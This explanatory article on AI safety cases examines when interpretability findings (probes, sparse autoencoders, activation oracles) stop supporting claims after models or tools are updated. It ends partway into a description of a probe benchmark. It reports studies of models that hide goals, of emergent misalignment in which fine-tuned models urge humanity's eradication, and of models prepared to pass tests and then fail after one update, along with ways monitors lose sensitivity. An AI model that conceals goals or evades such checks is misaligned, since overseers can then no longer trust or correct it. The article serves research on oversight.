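# When interpretability evidence goes stale: model updates, interpreter changes and re-validation

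## Models, interpreters and safety cases: the background

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Researchers use its tools to examine the numbers a language model computes while producing an answer, looking for things that conversation alone may not reveal, such as whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Developers now include some of this work in the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic experimented with several interpretability tools when it assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

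Each such result describes one version of a model, examined with one version of a tool, and developers change both often. Whether the result still holds after a change is partly a question for experiments and partly one for safety engineers, who have decades of experience with evidence about systems that change.

### Checkpoints and updates

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved set of those weights. Two versions of a model are different checkpoints, even if they share a product name, and an update is any change from one checkpoint to the next.

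Quantization is the mildest common update. It stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The developer wants the model to behave as before, and it often comes close, but nearly every weight has changed slightly.

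Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach a model legal drafting. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory and compute. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of them. If W is a grid of weights, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, then B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The correction can then act along at most 16 directions, though it may be large along those.

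Further post-training usually changes a model more deeply. Post-training follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. It includes both training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some outputs and so makes them more likely. Another round can shift every weight, and it aims to change behavior that safety findings tend to describe, such as when the model refuses, how long it persists at a task and how candidly it reports failure.

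A new release may be the old model with more post-training, or it may come from a fresh pretraining run. In the second case, the old and new weights do not correspond one to one. The new model may also have more layers or wider ones, in which case a tool built for the old model cannot run on it.

### What the tools read

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. These numbers are called activations, and they change with the input even though the model's weights stay the same.

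The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. They collect activations from harmful and harmless requests and fit a formula that separates the two. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b by multiplying each number in the activation h by a learned coefficient in w, adding up the products and adding a constant b. A high score means the request is probably harmful.

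Two measures describe how well a probe performs. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. A detector in use also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold. To get a rate of 1%, a developer scores a large set of harmless cases and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. At that rate, a million harmless messages a day would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

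A probe detects only what its builders thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts chosen in advance. It is a second network that approximates an activation h as a sum of items from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where all but a few of the coefficients f are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few items. The items d are called its features, and some match ideas a person would recognise, such as a particular city or an apologetic tone.

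Dictionaries contain many thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. The model receives the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. This description is a guess based on a sample of text, and a different model or sample may produce a different description.

Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation. A circuit is the part of the network thought to turn those representations into a given behaviour, such as the components that copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it to see whether the behaviour persists, then disabling only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

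Activation oracles take a more direct route. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as input and answers plain-language questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. Some examples asked about the instructions the model had received. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to guess the words just before or after the activations it was given. To use the oracle, a researcher runs the subject model (the model under examination) on a prompt and collects activations v from one layer. The researcher then writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholder tokens in front of it. Near the start of the oracle's own computation, the procedure adds v to the activation h at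 each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v and discards its length, so an update that only lengthened the subject model's activations would not change the oracle's input. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the original model and then applied it, without further training, to fine-tuned versions.

An auditing agent is an AI system that runs a whole investigation. It may chat with the subject model, use probes, features or an oracle, decide what to try next and write up a conclusion. The word "interpreter" covers anything that turns a subject model's internals into a finding, from a linear probe to an auditing agent.

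### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators first asked the nuclear industry for something similar in 1965, and the practice later spread to aviation, cars and defence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective in the paper's sample case is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers. The scope specifies the model, its safeguards, who has access to it, and how much it can improve before the developer must write a new case.

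In a safety case, interpretability evidence would support claims that behaviour alone cannot settle. For example, a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, so a clean test record would be weak evidence of safety. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models able to undermine their own evaluations. The first relies on interpretability. In it, a hypothetical developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model, has a weaker and more trustworthy model label the features, and picks out those connected with deception or harmful plans. The developer then monitors these features while the model is in use and ends any session in which a high-concern feature activates. To validate the features, the developer deliberately trains other models, called "model organisms", to misbehave. The features must be active every time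 an organism misbehaves, and switching them off must stop the misbehaviour. A broadly similar case could use probes instead of features.

The problem of model updates already arises in the sketch. The convenient way to validate is to learn the features once, on the pretrained model, and reuse them on the organisms derived from it, but the author notes that this works only "in the optimistic scenario where the features are stable under posttraining". Rerunning the entire pipeline on each organism takes more work but does not need stable features. All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, and the author judges that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

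Published safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are still closer to sketches than to the documents a nuclear regulator would expect. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct one. Anthropic (2025) spent six months on its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, but described it as "not currently load-bearing" under its own policy. Google DeepMind published a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on that case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not establish whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model, and they wanted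 an explicit account of what would invalidate it.

For safety engineers, a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify only the deployment decision. Practice is changing, at least by the companies' own account. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026 (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*), and in November it listed them among the processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

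### The five parts of a finding

A checkable finding has five parts: a claim about a subject model, the checkpoint the claim concerns, the interpreter, the inputs, and a decision rule that turns the interpreter's output into a verdict. Statements like "the probe works" and "the oracle found nothing" are too vague to check after an update.

One experiment by Karvonen and colleagues illustrates all five parts. They used versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, each fine-tuned to play a game in which it hints at a secret word without stating it. The table uses a version whose secret word is "tree". Each change in the right-hand column alters only one part.

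| Part | In this finding | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is concealing the word "tree" | A reader widens it to "the model has no other secret" |
| Checkpoint | One fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B-IT | The developer quantizes that version, or trains it to conceal "moon" |
| Interpreter | An oracle trained on activations from the original Gemma-2-9B-IT | Researchers retrain the oracle on more kinds of question |
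| Inputs | Prompts that try to draw out the word, with the activations on all their tokens | An auditor uses ordinary conversations, or reads one token only |
| Decision rule | One hand-written question; the answer counts if it gives the word | The auditor rewords the question, or asks ten times and takes the majority answer |

Small choices in the lower rows matter. For the decision rule, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. For the inputs, they found that reading a single token could work better than reading the full sequence in this game. A change of claim is the easiest to miss because it needs no new computation. It can happen when someone shortens a technical result for a summary.

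The interpreter row also shows that a finding can depend on two checkpoints. The oracle was trained to read one model, and the researchers applied it to another. The same is true of any probe or sparse autoencoder that a developer fits to one checkpoint's activations and reuses on the next.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has checkpoint A, a general assistant that the developer's engineers use for programming. Its safety case includes the claim that A does not pursue concealed goals. Anthropic made a similar claim about a real model in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it stated that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage.

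Three pieces of evidence support the claim about A. For the first, the developer trained a linear probe on A's activations to detect deceptive answers, then set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1%. The developer next ran the probe on 2,000 test conversations in which A had something to gain by misleading the user. The probe flagged 22, close to the 20 false alarms expected if A had misled nobody.

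The second piece comes from O1, an activation oracle trained on A's activations. For each of 200 audit prompts, the developer asked O1 whether the assistant was pursuing a goal hidden from the user. O1 answered "yes" three times, and staff traced all three to role-play the user had requested. The third piece is a series of staged behavioural tests in which A never took the chance to do something forbidden while apparently unobserved.

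The three partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A model that recognises staged situations could pass the behavioural tests while hiding a goal, which is why the model's internals are examined too. The probe has a measured error rate but detects only the kind of deception in its training data, whereas O1 can be asked any question but has no measured error rate for its answers. The probe and O1 are not independent, because both were trained to read A's activations, and a change in those activations could make both wrong at once.

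The developer then fine-tunes A on several months of its engineers' corrections and calls the result checkpoint B. In the same month it replaces O1 with O2, a newer oracle trained on a wider range of questions. B writes better code, and O2 gives fuller answers. The safety case still cites 200 answers from O1 and a threshold set on A's activations, although the engineers now work with B.

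## What staleness is, and when a finding carries over to a new version

The developer's record about checkpoint A is still accurate. O1 answered "yes" three times in 200, and the probe flagged 22 of 2,000 conversations. But the claim in the safety case is about the assistant the engineers use, which is now B.

### Lost justification

A finding is stale when a change to the model or the interpreter means it no longer gives good reason to believe its claim. The claim may still be true. For example, B may be as free of concealed goals as A was, but the developer has no grounds yet for saying so.

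Safety engineers treat open doubts in much the same way. They use the word "defeater" for a doubt that, if correct, would undercut an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of a draft safety case, several of them still open, and treats an open one as a sign that the case needs more evidence at that point, not that it will fail. An update whose effects nobody has examined is an open defeater.

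Staleness is easy to confuse with other problems that need different remedies. For example, a finding can be wrong from the start. Suppose the developer's probe had learned to respond to long, hedged answers because most of the deceptive examples in its training data were long and hedged. Its clean result on A would never have supported the claim, so the finding would not be stale. The developer would have to withdraw it and distrust every other result from that probe.

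A claim can also become false. If the engineers' corrections have taught B to hide failed tests, then "the assistant does not deceive its users" was true of A but is false of B, whatever evidence anyone holds. The evidence often goes stale when this happens, but not always, because a developer can have excellent reasons to carry a finding over and still be wrong.

Finally, the inputs can change while the model and the interpreter stay the same. The developer set the probe's threshold on ordinary conversations. If the engineers start leaving A to work alone for hours on a large codebase, the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for those long transcripts. The finding is still as well supported as before for ordinary conversations, but the developer needs to test the same probe on the new kind of input. After an update, even the original inputs may give different results.

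### Hard cases

Suppose B has no hidden goals, and the developer, who never checked, goes on citing O1's answers about A. The developer's claim about B is true, but the finding is still stale, because the developer would be citing the same 200 answers if the corrections had given B a hidden goal. If a later audit clears B, the developer has good evidence from then on, but the claim was still unsupported in the months before. If the developer had instead audited the model again after each of 20 similar updates and the old answers had held every time, that record would be a reason to expect them to hold after the next update. The more closely the next update resembled the earlier ones, the stronger that reason would be.

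A new system prompt is harder to classify. The system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation. Changing it alters the activations on all the text that follows, and therefore a probe's scores. The weights stay the same, so under the definition used here this is a shift in the inputs. Users meet the weights and the prompt as one product, which is a good reason to name the prompt in the scope of the safety case. But the distinction still matters, because if the weights are the same, A could already do whatever the assistant now does under the new prompt.

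That can offer little reassurance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts are present. They also found that mixing harmless data into harmful training data, or following it with harmless fine-tuning, can hide misbehaviour from generic tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the harmful data. A system prompt that resembles that data could bring out such behaviour without any update to the model. In that case, the developer's 200 prompts were never enough to support its claim that A pursues no concealed goals under any prompt.

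A better interpreter may also contradict the old one. Suppose O2 reads the stored activations of A and answers "yes" on 31 of the 200 prompts, where O1 answered "yes" on only three. A has not changed, so either O1's finding was wrong from the start, or it was right and O2 is wrong, perhaps because its wider training has made it more likely to say "yes". Until someone settles the matter, O1's answers no longer give good reason to believe the claim, so the finding is stale. A finding can therefore be both stale and mistaken, and we can know that it is stale long before we know whether it was mistaken.

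### "We found X" and "we found nothing"

The secret-word experiment by Karvonen and colleagues produced a positive finding, that the model is concealing the word "tree". After an update, an auditor knows what to look for and can usually check whether the finding holds by giving the new checkpoint a few prompts that try to draw out "tree". One clear success is enough to show that it does.

"O1 found no concealed goal" offers no such target, because it covers every goal the model might have. The evidence for it depends on how likely O1 was to notice a concealed goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a concealed goal. The oracle reports a goal 80% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there is none. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to 2.2%. If an update changes the activations so that the oracle catches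 a real goal only 20% of the time, a report of nothing lowers the probability only to 8.2%. A report of a goal from the weakened oracle would still raise it to 69%, compared with 90% before the update.

The developer cannot detect the tool's loss of sensitivity from its reports alone, because a weakened tool and a clean model both produce "nothing found". A rise in false reports, which would undermine positive findings, is easier to notice because staff begin investigating goals that the model does not have.

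Negative findings are more vulnerable than positive ones to both model updates and new interpreters. An update can add a goal that did not exist at the time of the audit without changing anything the audit examined. A better interpreter needs only one well-supported discovery to overturn "we found nothing", whereas overturning "we found X" requires explaining away the evidence for X. Some claims of absence sound positive. "The model always refuses requests for explosives" means that no prompt gets past the refusal, so it is just as vulnerable. Most of the claims that matter in a safety case are also claims of absence, including the claim that A pursues no concealed goals.

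### The carry-over argument

A developer who wants to keep an old finding without repeating the work needs an argument of this form:

1. The developer had good reason for the finding about A.
2. B differs from A only in ways that the finding does not depend on.
3. So the finding holds for B.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern of this type for systems that keep changing, in which a developer argues by comparison that a new version is as safe as the last. The paper classes this as inductive reasoning, which can give strong support but not proof, and warns that each change may invalidate earlier evidence.

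Whether a finding carries over from A to B depends mostly on the premise that B differs only in irrelevant ways (the irrelevance premise). Supporting this premise requires knowing what the update changed and what the finding depends on. Occasionally both are known. Suppose a probe reads the activations at layer 20, and the update altered only the layers after it. For any given text, B then computes exactly the same activations at layer 20 as A did, so the probe gives the same score. If the probe detects harmful requests, that ability is certain to carry over. A prediction that the model will refuse those requests might not, because the later layers determine how the model uses those activations.

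Most updates change every layer, so developers must rely on indirect reasons to think a finding still holds. They usually argue that the weights changed little, the training data were benign, the behaviour is the same, or the internals look similar.

### Small changes to the weights

A finding that depends on some score s inside the model will survive if s barely moves. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the change in the score is roughly

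Δs ≈ g · Δθ

where g lists how sensitive the score is to each weight. The size of Δθ limits the size of Δs only when one also knows g. Two updates of equal length can leave s untouched or shift it as far as the sensitivity allows, depending on their direction. Rounding errors from quantization have no particular aim, but fine-tuning moves the weights in whichever direction improves the answers in the new data.

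Refusals seem to depend on a small part of the network. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier research that traces safety training to sparse regions of the weights and to the first few tokens of an answer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how sharply a model's refusals respond to small weight changes in each block of the network. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that sensitivity was 11.2 times higher in one block of the final layer, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions was 1.2 times higher in the same block. A developer who measured only the total distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning would miss this difference.

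A small weight change is a good reason to carry a finding over to a new version if we have also measured how sensitive the relevant score is to weight changes, but a weak reason otherwise.

### Benign training data

The developer's corrections contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken a model's safety. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small number of adversarial examples could remove a model's refusals, and that ordinary data could weaken them too. *SafeTune* (2026) recounts that fine-tuning a frontier model on a standard instruction dataset with no harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests more often. Later teams found the same effect in several families of open-weight models, including when they fine-tuned with LoRA.

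The size of the damage varies a great deal. Guo and colleagues report one of the worst cases. They started with checkpoints that gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers, called the attack success rate, to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who watched only for lost ability might have noticed little. The damage was comparable whether the examples were chosen at random, conflicted most with the safety training or conflicted least with it.

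Other studies found smaller effects. Across five model families in *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning for ordinary tasks raised the average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examined guard models, which screen requests or answers for harm, and found a rise from 9.2% to 17.1% after harmless fine-tuning. The rise was 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.2 on another. These figures come from different models, training recipes and tests, so they cannot be ranked, and they do not show how likely a particular update is to weaken refusals. They do show that harmless training data does not guarantee unchanged refusals. Whether a finding about refusal still holds depends on how training changed the weights.

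### Narrow data, broad change

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data in a narrow field can change its behavior outside that field. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without saying so. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes gave users dangerous advice and argued for the eradication of humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So neither fine-tuning itself nor insecure code alone explains the result.

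The reported misalignment rate depended on which questions the model was asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger set of tests. Training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences, and by 23.1 points on a deception test.

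They then trained 12 open models, each on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds (starting points for the training). Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and susceptibility rose with model size (r = 0.67). The misalignment also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining.

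That conclusion is probably too reassuring for data other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* trained three models, on medical, financial and sports data, and sampled eight answers from each model to each of 168 prompts outside its field. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the format of the data matters as well as its contents. They rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. The weak results with insecure code in smaller models may therefore be partly due to the format.

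Li and colleagues also found something more useful for the irrelevance premise: the damage is uneven and partly predictable. They recorded the original model's activations on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and on the training data, then measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with a correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted the alignment of individual answers from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

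A developer could use this to argue that a finding is safer if its prompts lie far from the new data. However, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation on groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, so it predicts any single prompt less well. It also concerns harmful answers after harmful training, not how refusals erode after benign training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. This gives the benign case some support. Harmless fine-tuning can break a model's refusals without causing the wider hostility that Betley and colleagues saw. The developer's corrections are therefore a better reason to carry over "B has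 not turned against its users" than "B refuses harmful requests".

### Unchanged behaviour

If the developer reruns the old behavioural tests on B and gets the same scores, how strongly this supports carrying the finding over depends first on what the tests measure. Domingues and colleagues scored their models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, using 3,202 test items. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had very different profiles across the eight, so the overall rate could stay the same between versions even if deception rose and flattery fell.

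Even a full profile covers only the prompts in the test, so it can miss the kind of model that misbehaves on cue. Relying on behaviour to carry over an interpretability finding is also circular. The developer examined A's internals because a model could behave well in tests and still hide a goal. If identical test scores are the only reason to apply the probe result to B, the behavioural tests are still the only evidence about B.

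Larger test sets would not fully cure these faults. According to a theorem presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), no amount of testing on A can remove the limits on what those tests can prove about the model after its next update.

### The hair-trigger theorem

The theorem comes from *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an answer the model must not give to input x. A model f is O-aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. A perfect behavioural test would check this condition.

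Next they consider an update. Let θ be the model's weights, V a set of training examples and L the loss, a measure of error that training reduces. One step of training gives the new weights

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where the gradient ∇L shows how the loss responds to each weight, and α, the step size, sets how far to move. A model is V-robust if it stays O-aligned after such a step for every step size, including zero. This is a modest demand, since real fine-tuning takes many steps.

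The theorem shows that a model can be O-aligned without being V-robust, and that no black-box test, which sees only inputs and outputs, can certify that a model is V-robust, even with unlimited queries. Both results hold for any non-empty O and V, even when every example in V is harmless.

Even unlimited queries to a network can't always show how it will behave after an update. Suppose two networks each multiply their input x by one weight and then by another. The first uses 2 and then 3, and the second uses 1 and then 6. Both compute 6x, so no query can distinguish them. Each is then trained for one step on the same example, where the input is 1 and the right answer is 5, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first network's weights become 1.7 and 2.8, so it computes 4.76x. The second network's weights become 0.4 and 5.9, so it computes 2.36x, about half the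 first network's output.

In a larger network the weights are grids of numbers W₁ and W₂, and one can insert any invertible grid A between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The two models compute the same function but have different gradients. Bakman and colleagues prove that every robust model has such a twin, which gives a chosen forbidden answer after one step on V. They also prove that with a hidden layer of width h, a single update can bring out as many as h − 1 chosen forbidden pairs at once, so the number that can be hidden grows in proportion to the layer's width.

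These results concern what tests can prove, and they do not imply that typical models have such a flaw. The proof also assumes squared error, a network with a single numerical output, and updates to only the last two layers, and it excludes certain degenerate cases. Bakman and colleagues remark that the idea extends to other loss functions. The proof does not strictly cover a language model trained in the usual way, which is one reason for their experiments.

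The study used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a second version of each that was deliberately prepared to pass the tests and then fail after an update. Both versions then received one training step on 32 harmless, general-purpose examples from the Alpaca dataset. In the jailbreak safety test, another model judged whether answers to harmful questions were safe. The honesty test measured accuracy on trivia and general-knowledge questions. The privacy test measured the share of information about fictitious authors that the model revealed after it was supposed to have forgotten it.

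| Test (Llama-3.2-3B) | Original model, before and after | Prepared model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 0.970 → 0.970 | 0.929 → 0.543 |
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.947 → 0.427 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 |
| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 0.490 → 0.488 | 0.469 → 0.134 |
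| Private information revealed (lower is better) | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

The prepared Mistral model behaved similarly. Its share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 0.948 to 0.044, and its privacy score also went from 0 to 1. The prepared privacy models kept most of their knowledge of real authors and world facts at this step size, so general damage seems less likely to explain a drop in trivia accuracy.

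The failures did not occur after every update. After one step on mathematics problems, the prepared Llama model still scored 0.923 on AdvBench and revealed no private information. Another set of general instructions, Dolly, cut the AdvBench score to 0.223 but barely changed trivia accuracy. The damage eased somewhat but lasted with more training on the original examples, and the AdvBench score was 0.185 after 200 steps, compared with 0.023 after two. A developer whose trial update used mathematics problems would have found almost nothing wrong, so a trial update is informative only if it resembles the planned one.

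Bakman and colleagues do not claim that models become this fragile by accident, and the models they had not prepared this way stayed stable after the single step. They leave open how often milder forms arise in normal training. They also concede that a thorough enough test might expose the prepared language models, which, unlike the twins in the proof, do not behave exactly like a robust model. They respond that whoever prepares such a model can make it pass any fixed benchmark known in advance.

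The theorem limits what black-box tests can forecast. After the update, they can still measure what B does, but the same limit applies to forecasts about B's successor. Bakman and colleagues conclude that any certificate of robustness has to draw on the weights, the update rule or behaviour after the update. Interpretability could therefore help, since anyone who reads the weights can tell the twins apart.

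However, access to internals would not help every test. In the twin model, the hidden activation h becomes Ah. If a linear probe with coefficients w gives the score w·h + b on the original, then a probe with coefficients (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same scores on the twin. A freshly fitted probe could therefore work equally well on the robust model and the fragile one. The old probe, reused without refitting, might give quite different scores on the twin, even though the two models answer every question identically. The twins differ in how they will respond to training, which matters for safety but which few interpretability tools measure. Bakman and colleagues call for future work on white-box tests, which use the weights or activations, but did not try any on their prepared models.

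*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) is an early attempt to use a model's weights before fine-tuning to predict its mechanisms afterward. On four small tasks with Mistral-7B, its predicted circuits matched those of the fully fine-tuned model better than circuits from methods that used only the model's old state. The tasks are standard in circuit research, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and the fine-tuned model solved all of them perfectly. Predicting a concealed goal would be much harder than predicting circuits for tasks like these.

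### Similar internals

If the internals of A and B look similar, we may be able to trust a finding about A's internals for B too. That depends on which internals look similar and what the finding claims about them.

Guo and colleagues examined the refusal signal in a checkpoint that 100 harmless examples had broken. At each layer they translated the activations into words, using the model's own final step, and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. In the safe checkpoint, the refusal word was stronger in the last layers. In the broken one, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. They then swapped activations between the two checkpoints one layer at a time and found that the outcome switched mainly at the final layer. Opening the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack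 success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

A probe that detected harmful requests from the refusal signal might therefore have kept working after the model stopped refusing. The finding "the model recognises harmful requests" would still have been true, but "the model refuses them" would have become false. A safety case could no longer have used the first as evidence for the second.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly separate models arrange the same inputs. Across different architectures, the similarity score was 0.875 in the layers before the models reached an answer but only 0.274 in the layers after. The features the models shared did not necessarily cause their answers. This result is most relevant to a new release pretrained from scratch, because its weights have no common starting point with the old ones.

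A finding may also fail to carry over between models fine-tuned from the same model. Earlier research had suggested that emergently misaligned models share a single direction in their activations, and that removing it could reduce the misalignment. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of one model, Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from the versions trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. Between the medical and insecure-code versions, the similarity was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misalignment went up. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, uses the term "semantic drift" for the general hazard that the meaning of an internal representation can shift from one checkpoint to another.

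Some findings survive a damaging update. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the aligned version of Llama-3.3-70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data. The fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the old honesty direction to the damaged model's activations raised the honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both above the original score. Misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8%.

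The researchers infer that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their evidence is good because it comes from an experiment on the updated model rather than from a resemblance between the checkpoints. It supports the specific finding that pushing along this direction still makes the model more honest. It is weaker evidence that the direction still works as a detector, since an update can leave a direction in place and still shift every score along it past the old threshold.

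## Probes after an update: signal moved or signal lost

In the invented example, the developer fitted a probe for deceptive answers to checkpoint A's activations. If the developer applies it to checkpoint B without refitting, it is a frozen probe. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how well frozen probes work after an update. In most of them, the property could still be read from the updated model's activations, but the frozen probe no longer read it well.

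### How a frozen probe fails

On checkpoint A the probe computes a score s = w·h + b. Suppose the update replaces every activation h with

h′ = Mh + d

Here M is a grid of numbers that can rotate, stretch or flatten the space of activations, and d is a shift that is the same for every input. The frozen probe now computes

s′ = w·(Mh + d) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·d + b)

So the old probe gives the same scores on B as a probe with coefficients Mᵀw and constant w·d + b would give on A. The change in the constant shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUC unchanged, but the old threshold may now raise too many or too few alarms. The change in the coefficients can reorder the scores and so change the AUC.

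Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first averages 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the second is unrelated to harm. A probe that reads only the first number has an AUC of 0.98. An update then rotates all activations by 30 degrees, so the old probe reads 0.87 times the old first number minus 0.5 times the old second number. If the second number also has a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is still 0.97. But if the second number tracks something that varies more, such as the topic of the text, and has a standard deviation of 5, the AUC drops to 0.76. The activations still separate the two kinds of request as well as before, and a new probe that reads along the rotated direction would have an AUC of 0.98.

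As with the twin models of the hair-trigger theorem, if M has an inverse, a probe with

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·d

gives exactly the old scores on the new activations. In that case the signal has moved. If M flattens the only direction that carried the property, it has no inverse and no new probe at that layer can help, because the signal is gone. Real updates are messier than either case. They change different inputs in different ways, so no single M and d describes them exactly.

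### Duan's benchmark

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have roughly 2 and 7 billion weights. The probes covered four properties, which Duan calls monitors:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful prompts against harmless ones.
- **Privacy:** text that contains personal information against text that does not.
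- **Refusal:** unsafe prompts against safe prompts that resemble them, from a test set called XSTest.
- **High stakes:** high-stakes situations against low-stakes ones on the same topics, written from templates.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. Duan fitted linear probes to the activations on the last token of the prompt, at six layers of each model. Duan trained five probes per layer, each on a different random 85% of the training examples.

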